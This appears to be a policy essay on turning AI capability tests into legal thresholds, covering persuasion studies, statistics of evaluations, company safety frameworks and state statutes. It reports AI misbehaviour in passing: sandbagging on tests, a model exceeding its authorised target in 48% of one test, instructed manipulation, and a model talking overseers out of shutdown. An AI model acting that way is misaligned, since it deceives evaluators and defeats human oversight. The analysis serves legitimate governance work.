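Manipulation is a better basis for a legal threshold than persuasion, but someone has to decide how a person's mind was changed. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. This standard works for judging a particular practice but is less useful for deciding which models are dangerous before anyone has used them, which requires testing them.

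### AI against champion debaters

The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

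The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
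| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

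The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, as their sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

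A legislature could weaken AI persuasion without measuring the model's abilities by limiting how much and how fast a campaign's chatbot writes, but this would also make the chatbot worse at useful tasks such as explaining a tax form.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. The fundraisers' firm had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. This shows that AI can change behaviour as well as stated opinions, although giving away part of a small windfall is an easy decision.

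A law covering any model that out-persuades human experts would probably already cover most leading chatbots. The models in these experiments ranged from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4, so this threshold would do little to single out the most dangerous ones.

### Lasting effects across a population

These results mainly describe what people thought or gave just after one conversation. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments, five to ten months after the experiments. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate follow-up to the donation experiment after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

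A threshold for danger to society would need to measure lasting effects across a population. As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to have one such conversation. The average shift across all voters would be:

just afterwards: 0.05 × 12.9 ≈ 0.65 points

months later: 0.05 × 1.9 ≈ 0.1 points

These are points on an agreement scale, not percentages of the vote. A rival campaign using the same model could also cancel much of the effect. Reaching even 5% of voters would be hard, because the participants were paid and few voters will spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot.

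Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If a popular assistant leaned slightly towards one side in every conversation, each conversation might renew its effect on users' views. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research into whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. They also note that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A law aimed at that danger would do better to count a company's users than to measure how persuasive its model is.

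### Measuring manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation separately from its results. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or promoting one of two investment funds. A second group chatted with a model that was also told to use manipulative techniques, including guilt, fear and false urgency. A third group read cards that favoured one side. The researchers invented the funds, as well as the food supplements and charities used in the study, because it would have been unethical to cause participants real harm.

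In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The share of people who changed their views on policy did not differ significantly, but the instructions did help on some measures in the finance and health tasks. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and attacks on other groups with more, though these are only correlations.

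For a legal test of manipulation, testers could compare a model's results with and without manipulative techniques and treat the difference as the effect of manipulation. Counting the techniques instead could catch a clumsy model and miss a subtle one, and counting changed minds could not distinguish manipulation from good argument. On policy, the difference between results with and without the techniques was too small for this study to detect.

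The results also varied by country and subject. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where one version was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. The health cards, which looked like reviews from focus groups, may have been more convincing than the others. A developer could therefore lower its model's measured effect by writing more convincing cards, so a law that used this kind of test would have to specify the baseline material.

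### Reasons for tracking persuasion or dropping it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and autonomy. A model reached the highest persuasion level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

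OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations. OpenAI's position is consistent, but it depends on a definition of severe harm that excludes damage to democracy unless people die or lose a great deal of money. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that the company was downgrading or excluding key risks, and Fortune (2025) reported that other critics singled out the removal of persuasion. The framework still includes one form of persuasion, social engineering (tricking people into giving an attacker access or information), in its research category for long-range autonomy.

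By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation. A representative told Axios that the company had also developed new tests for it. Google DeepMind (2026) says the reason is that, as AI becomes part of everyday life, people need to know that nobody can misuse it to manipulate them.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe additional harm can reasonably be expected as a result. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and argues against very costly security for such a model because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy reflects a similar view, so the companies disagree less about the danger than their lists of dangerous capabilities suggest.

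The EU's voluntary code lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that developers must assess, alongside loss of control. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers have to write scenarios of how each risk could arise. The wider list of harms they must consider includes damage to fundamental rights and democratic processes, so a risk can count even if it causes no deaths. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. That small number makes a vague category easier to accept.

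The code has already affected OpenAI, which covers harmful manipulation in its legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, but still does not track it in its Preparedness Framework.

American drafters mostly mention deception in the context of a model hiding something from its developer or escaping control. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophe in terms of a single incident, so a slow change in public opinion does not obviously qualify.

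### Free speech in the United States

American drafters would also face a constitutional problem. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records to market medicines to doctors. It held that a state may not burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. A statute that regulated models because they are persuasive would come very close to imposing such a burden. Courts usually uphold a law aimed at the content of speech only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test.

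False speech has some protection too. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours. Governments can still punish fraud and misleading advertising. A law on models that defraud people would therefore be easier to defend in court than one on models that sway voters.

A model probably has no right to free speech, but its developer, the campaigner who uses it and the people who read its messages may all have rights at stake. The law is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

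A legislator could reasonably argue that a duty to test a model and report the results does not silence anyone, but that may not be enough to satisfy the First Amendment. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by making social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to report on political manipulation could fail for the same reason. A duty to publish the results of a defined experiment would be easier to defend because it is more factual.

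European law also protects speech, but it gives governments more room for proportionate restrictions. This makes it easier for the EU to include manipulation in its rules.

### A model that tells only the truth

Suppose a model never states a falsehood but shifts opinions twice as far as a champion debater. A health ministry uses the model to encourage vaccination, and the model presents the benefits and risks fairly. An opposing group then uses it to tell parents that 12 children fell seriously ill after the vaccine. This is true, but 10 million children had the vaccine, and about 12 of them would have fallen ill anyway. If the group wants parents to conclude that the vaccine is dangerous, the group is deceiving them with true statements.

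A capability threshold has to treat the two campaigns alike, as it does hacking and security testing. OpenAI's 2025 framework would not track the model's persuasiveness, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk would not include it. Google DeepMind might decide that the model met its threshold if its assessors regarded the selective use of true statements as manipulative and expected severe harm. A developer following the EU code would have to assess the risk but could find it acceptable. American courts would be especially reluctant to let a state restrict the ministry's campaign because it consists of accurate speech on a public question.

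Even the fair campaign could be called manipulative if it gives people true claims faster than they can think about them. Hackenburg and colleagues consider a related possibility, that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to argue back. Opinions formed with little thought tend to fade faster, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its initial effect over time as the human persuaders did. This is modest evidence that people were not just overwhelmed.

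A law could require both campaigns to disclose that the persuader is an AI and who is paying for it. This would give people more information for judging the argument, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The definition of a covered model should probably not include general persuasiveness. Testers can instead measure persuasiveness where it contributes to a danger the law already covers, such as a model tricking an employee into revealing a password or talking its overseers out of shutting it down.

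## Why a test score is hard to turn into a legal line

Tests of hacking, biology or persuasion produce a number, and a law has to turn that number into a yes or a no. Suppose a statute covers any model that can finish a named practice network at least half the time. Claude Mythos Preview finished one of AISI's networks in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly have produced that result, so the test cannot show whether the statute would cover Mythos Preview.

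### Chance

That range is a 95% confidence interval, and it narrows as testers add attempts. The whole interval lies below 50% after about 30 attempts if the score is 30%, and after about 380 if the score is 45%. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy costs $168, so 380 attempts would cost about $64,000, which a large developer can easily afford. More attempts don't help if the model's true rate is exactly at the threshold. Engineers who approve factory processes have the same difficulty, and *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows that a process exactly at its threshold passes about half the time. A statute therefore has to provide for results that stay unclear.

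Some common ways of calculating the interval fail on small tests. The bootstrap redraws from the results at random many times to see how much the score varies. If a model fails all 15 attempts, every redraw also consists of 15 failures, so the interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. In the simulations of *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a bootstrap interval that should contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only about 69% of the time with 15 pass-or-fail results. The Wilson interval, another standard formula, did so about 96% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found that Wilson intervals work well on small tests. A regulation can specify which method to use.

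Test questions also tend to resemble each other, so a long test may contain less information than its length suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number in each family of similar questions, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. A test with 520 questions in families of ten, with ρ = 0.1, gives about as much information as 520 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 274 independent questions. Testers therefore learn more by adding new kinds of question than by rewording old ones.

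### Rare dangers

If few models are dangerous, even a fairly accurate test can be wrong about most of the models it flags. If 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and the test is right about 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones, it will flag 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones. Only about a third of the flagged models are then dangerous.

One remedy is to test a group in which danger is more common. If a compute threshold first picked out 100 models of which 30 were dangerous, the same test would flag 27 dangerous models and 7 harmless ones, so about 79% of the flagged models would be dangerous. Another remedy is to give every flagged model a second test. If the second test is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 81% of the models that both tests flag are dangerous. However, the two tests together miss about one dangerous model in five, compared with one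 in ten for the first test alone. It is also hard to make the tests independent, since two tests that use the same harness may go wrong for the same reason.

A model may also behave dangerously only on rare occasions. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.57%. That still allows up to 57,000 harmful answers to ten million similar requests. If the true rate is 0.1%, testers using 520 prompts will see no harmful answers 59% of the time, and they need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%. For a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, 299 prompts are enough. Ordinary test sets are therefore quite good at ruling out common failures. For very rare ones, Kaur argues that larger test sets soon become impractical and that developers should rely on other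 evidence.

Relying on these figures also means assuming that the prompts are a fair sample of what people ask. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular safety tests were over three times as similar to each other as to ordinary chatbot requests. This may not matter for deliberate attacks, which the tests are supposed to imitate, but she knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

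### Harnesses and budgets

A score is a lower bound on ability, because better elicitation might raise it. The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. The games have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, but the same model got very different scores under two harnesses, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports:

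| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations to fit in its memory. A law with a threshold of 80% would cover Astra with the adapter but not with the standard harness. Cost does not justify ignoring the higher score, since the best run with the adapter cost about $19,000 and the best standard run about $26,000.

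ARC Prize runs the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other harness to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A law based on dangerous capabilities needs scores from the second, because a criminal will use whatever works best. It is easy to make the mistake of comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage did this when it set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

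A model's score also depends on how many tokens it may use, and the size of the effect varies by test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for up to 12 models given much larger token budgets than usual. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On a set of difficult medical conversations, a larger budget made almost no difference. On 71 capture-the-flag hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so nobody knows how high they would have scored with a larger budget.

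McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually make better use of large budgets. If a statute fixed the budget, test scores would therefore tend to understate the newest models' capabilities most. A better statute would require scores at several budgets and apply the threshold at the budget a serious attacker could use. The EU's code of practice already takes a similar approach. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the code must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers.

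The rule that a test score is a lower bound on a model's ability has exceptions. A model can score above its real ability if it cheats or saw the answers in training, and testers can inflate the score by giving the model help that an attacker would not have. In one set of conditions, McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was right and let them try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, retries added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because a hacker usually finds out whether an exploit worked. It is less realistic for laboratory work, where someone following a model's advice may wait weeks to learn that it was wrong.

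### Model or product

Testers can also confuse what a model can do with what its developer lets it do, by counting refusals as failures. Suppose a chatbot refuses 80 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 10 of the other 20. The chatbot scores 10%, but the model solved half of the tasks it attempted.

In one OpenAI test without production safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The figure is useful for deciding how securely to contain Sol during development. It is a poor guide to how often customers would see this behaviour, because they use Sol with the safeguards on.

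The best solution is to test models both with and without safeguards. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks developers to give outside evaluators the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must compare the model's risks with safeguards to its risks with its capabilities fully elicited. As with Heron, a model could then be covered because of its score without safeguards but lawful to sell because of its score with them. For an open-weight model, the score without safeguards should decide both coverage and release, since users can remove the safeguards.

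Results also go out of date when a developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

### Saturated and faulty tests

A saturated test cannot show how far past a threshold a model is. This matters if a law has two levels, as OpenAI's framework does, because a model that has just reached the first level and one far beyond the second may both score 100%.

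Changing to a harder test raises the question of which test the law means. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, lists results for Sol and Astra on two tests of writing exploits:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |

With a threshold of 50%, the law would cover both models if it used ExploitBench and neither if it used ExploitGym. A regulator who replaces a test should give the old and new versions to the same models and set the new threshold at the score that corresponds to the old one. This works only if some of those models still score below 100% on the old test.

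Tests can also contain mistakes. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real faults in published software. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers check 1,699 of the problems and discarded about two thirds of them, often because the automatic marking could reject a correct solution or the instructions were too vague. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining problems, though one round of checking probably didn't catch every mistake. If the marking rejects every correct answer to 10% of a test's problems, a model that hasn't memorised the accepted answers can score at most 90%, so a law with a threshold of 92% would never cover it.

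When scores level off at a low point, the scores alone cannot show whether the models have reached the limit of their ability. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding test, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens, and scores rose by only 0.3 points. The models may have reached their limit, the setup may have held them back, or some of the remaining problems may be impossible. Human experts need to attempt the problems that every model fails and check the marking. Kaur also proposes that independent bodies keep some tests secret so that developers cannot train on them.

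### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. If it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, its score understates its ability.

More questions do not solve this problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and fail every task on purpose. Such a model then has at least a 20% chance of looking harmless, whether the test has ten tasks or ten thousand. If a regulator began by thinking that the model was as likely to be dangerous as not, and harmless models always fail the tasks, the chance of danger after a perfectly clean result would still be:

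0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1) ≈ 17%

Testers can reduce the risk that a model hides its abilities by making tests more like ordinary work, giving the model extra training to bring out those abilities, reading its reasoning where possible, and comparing its test results with what it does in real use. The European Commission's code supports the last two methods by requiring developers to give outside evaluators the model's written reasoning, if available, and to monitor the model after release. None of these methods can prove that a model is doing its best, and a more capable model may be better at hiding that it is not.

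### Who gains from a low score

Companies like to advertise high scores, but a company whose model is close to a legal threshold gains from a low one. After Sol's embarrassingly low score on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI studied the games in detail and found that the harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two changes raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI would have had much less reason to investigate if the lower score had kept Sol outside a law.

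A developer can also get a low score by repeating the test. Suppose the law covers a model that succeeds in at least 5 of 10 attempts, and the model's true success rate is 60%. It has about a 17% chance of scoring below the threshold on one test. If the developer runs the test five times and submits the lowest result, the chance rises to about 60%, even though the submitted result is genuine.

The remedy is to make developers register each test in advance and report every run, including abandoned ones. Having someone else do the testing also helps. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres as assessors,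 because restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on developers for money.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

Showing that a model has an ability is called ruling it in. One success can be enough if testers can repeat it and know the model did not cheat. Ruling an ability out means showing that the model would fail even with the best elicitation a real attacker might use. Developers do this when they argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument and breaks it into a series of capability limits, each needing evidence that the model has not crossed it.

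A model's failure on a test is evidence that it lacks an ability only if a model with that ability would probably have succeeded. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, which means running the same test on a model known to have the ability. Suppose a team of expert testers gets a dangerous result from 90% of models that have the ability and 10% of those that do not. If the team fails to get one from a new model, the odds that the model has the ability fall to one ninth of what they were (0.1 ÷ 0.9). But if the team gets a dangerous result from 85% of models without the ability, instead of 10%, a failure cuts the odds by only a third. Kaur notes that AI companies often have models that could serve as controls but rarely publish the results. For an ability that no model is known to have, testers may have to use human experts as the control.

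Finding "no significant difference" between people with and without a model does not rule out uplift either. The uplift trial with 153 novices found no significant effect on its main outcome but could not rule out a doubling. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends equivalence testing, in which researchers state in advance how large an effect would matter and claim safety only if the data show that the true effect is smaller.

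### The same results under two rules

The burden of proof decides what happens when a test neither rules a capability in nor rules it out. Suppose again that the threshold is a success rate of 50%. One rule covers a model unless the developer rules out danger, so the whole 95% interval must lie below 50% for the model to escape. The other covers a model only once the regulator has shown danger, so the whole interval must lie above 50%. The models and results here are invented:

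| Model | Successes | 95% interval | Covered unless danger is ruled out | Covered only once danger is shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Yes | No |
| Tern | 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% | No | No |
| Kite | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | Yes | No |
| Crane | 70 of 100 | 60% to 79% | Yes | Yes |
| Finch | Not tested | 0% to 100% | Yes | No |

Wren and Tern have the same score, but the first rule exempts only Tern, because its developer ran more attempts. The second rule exempts Kite but covers Crane, so a developer who expects a high score has an incentive to test as little as possible. The first rule would also cover every untested model, including a student's project, so it needs another filter, such as training compute, to determine which developers must prove that their models should be exempt.

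A safety margin changes some of these results. The European Commission's code requires one that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. If regulators think a better harness could add 20 points to a score, they might lower the threshold from 50% to 30%. The first rule would then cover Tern, whose interval reaches 40%, and the second would cover Kite, whose interval starts at 35%. Because the margin can determine which models are covered, its size has to be public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for saying that it accounts for such uncertainty without saying how large its margin is.

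The rules can be compared by applying them to 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. Suppose the dangerous models succeed 70% of the time and the harmless ones 30%, with no safety margin. On average, the results would be:

| Test and rule | Dangerous models covered, of 5 | Harmless models covered, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts, covered unless danger is ruled out | 5.0 | 81 |
| 10 attempts, covered only once danger is shown | 0.7 | 0 |
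| 100 attempts, covered unless danger is ruled out | 5.0 | 2 |
| 100 attempts, covered only once danger is shown | 4.9 | 0 |

With ten attempts, the first rule covers 81 harmless models and the second misses more than four of the five dangerous ones. The first rule is better if missing a dangerous model is more than about 19 times as bad as covering a harmless one (81 ÷ 4.3). That seems likely if coverage only means filing a report, but it is less obvious if coverage means a ban, since each wrongly banned model could be a large loss to its developer and users.

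The same reasoning gives a standard of proof. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) sets out the usual rule for approving a product, which is to accept it only if the probability of failure is no more than:

cost of a wrong rejection ÷ (cost of a wrong acceptance + cost of a wrong rejection)

If wrongly clearing a dangerous model is as bad as wrongly covering a harmless one, the law should cover a model when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 50%, which matches the civil courts' standard of "more likely than not". If wrongly clearing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad, the limit falls to 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. A legislature that applies the civil standard to a catastrophic danger is therefore treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

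A strict standard can take a lot of testing to meet. Kaur considers a regulator with the same 100-to-1 ratio who begins with even odds that a model is unsafe, and calculates how many clean answers would show that the model's rate of harm is half the unacceptable level. The developer needs 915 clean answers if the unacceptable level is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

The European Commission's code puts the burden of proof on developers that sign it. They may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, and they must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification that includes the safety margins. However, the developer makes the first judgement itself. The FRONTIER Act would put the burden on the government in an emergency, because the Commerce Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before suspending a model.

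With 100 attempts, the two rules lead to almost the same outcome, so a legislature could avoid much of the argument about the burden of proof by paying for larger tests. But larger tests reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance. If Tern failed 70 of its 100 attempts because its harness kept deleting its notes, another thousand attempts would narrow the interval around a score that still understates what Tern can do.

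## Thresholds written by the developers

A legislature can also let the companies that run the tests set the capability thresholds, instead of writing any into law, as California, New York and Illinois have done. Their laws apply to developers based on training compute and revenue, require the largest ones to explain publicly how they decide that a model is dangerous, and fine them if they don't follow what they published.

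### How a company framework works

The three states built on the safety frameworks that AI companies were already publishing. A framework names a dangerous capability and a level of it, describes the tests for it, and states which safeguards a model at that level needs and who decides whether they are good enough. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum presents as a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds.

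At OpenAI, for example, staff test a new model and write up the results. If the model may have reached the High level, they also report on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow much the same steps under other names.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
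|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons, with others for other dangers | High and Critical | Critical capability levels |
| Evidence | Automated tests, expert red-teaming, trials with people | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | Early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the level |
| What follows | Safeguards, and a published report on the remaining risk | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Safeguards, and a written case that the risk is acceptable |
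| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Internal governance bodies |

At all three companies, employees decide whether a model their company wants to sell has crossed a threshold, and they have a lot of discretion. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, listed as an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

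### What the three statutes require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the first of the three bills, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the following January, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In May, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

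All three laws apply to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Of these developers, only "large" ones, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must write a framework. Only a few models exceed the compute threshold so far, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027.

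The three laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which sets the same minimum harm as the FRONTIER Act. A weapons risk meets the definition only if the model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon. This phrase describes the quality of the help, not its effect on the user, so advice that only a trained virologist could follow might qualify even if it gave a novice no uplift.

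AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers thresholds in a single clause, which requires the developer's framework to describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The thresholds may have several tiers. The developer must also describe how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews them when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

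SB 53 does not require a number, a particular test or a minimum level of safety. A developer could write that it sets thresholds case by case, although the phrase "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" implies that it has some. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is a little stricter because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same subjects, which gives officials a better reason to reject an empty description. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's wording.

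| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

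### Breaking a threshold and changing it

A large developer in California must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The Attorney General can sue a developer that does not comply for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the state can fine, $1 million is less than one day's revenue. The statute does not provide for withdrawing the model. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, such as reporting incidents, but the penalty clauses in California and Illinois cover only large developers.

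This arrangement creates more legal risk for companies that make precise commitments, so their lawyers will presumably prefer vague ones. Suppose one company promises not to release a model unless its filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and then releases one whose filter blocks 93%. It has plainly broken its framework. If a rival that promised "appropriate" safeguards releases a model whose filter blocks 60%, the Attorney General would find it much harder to prove a violation.

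The first company could also lower its threshold to 90%. In all three states it would have to publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, but it would not need anyone's approval. Read literally, the 30-day clause lets a company change its threshold on March 1, release the model on March 2 and publish the change on March 31. The report due at release would reveal part of this, because it has to summarise the risk assessment. A legislature could prevent this by making a change take effect only once the company has published it.

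Companies may also have one framework for legal purposes and another that is voluntary, as OpenAI does. The duty to comply probably does not cover promises that appear only in a voluntary document. SB 53 separately forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless they made the statements reasonably and in good faith. So a company could still be liable if it claimed to follow a voluntary threshold that it had dropped.

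### Why leave it to the companies

Developers know far more about their models than any legislature does. They have the unreleased versions, the test results and the engineers who can interpret them. The science of testing for dangerous capabilities is also young. A statute that named a test such as Zero Energy as its threshold could be out of date almost immediately, while a company can rewrite its framework in weeks. Publishing these frameworks lets outsiders compare approaches, and a legislature can later adopt the ones that work.

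SB 53's findings argue more modestly that major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law requires every large developer to follow that practice.

The evidence so far is stronger for the claim that companies know the most than for the claim that their thresholds can serve as a legal standard. Their levels are not comparable, as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's different findings on CBRN weapons show, and do not cover all the same dangers. Citing Meta, the Frontier Model Forum also describes a different kind of threshold. A company lists outcomes it will not tolerate and tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" a route to one of them. A model may then fall below the threshold only because a rival's model offers the same route. Two equally capable models could therefore need different safeguards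 in California, depending on which company trained them.

Developers can also weaken their thresholds and promises when keeping them becomes burdensome. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 had been in force for nearly eight weeks, but at most it required Anthropic to publish a justification for the change.

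Anthropic gave three reasons for replacing the pledge. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that the science of evaluation often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, which have been useful because they gave METR something to check.

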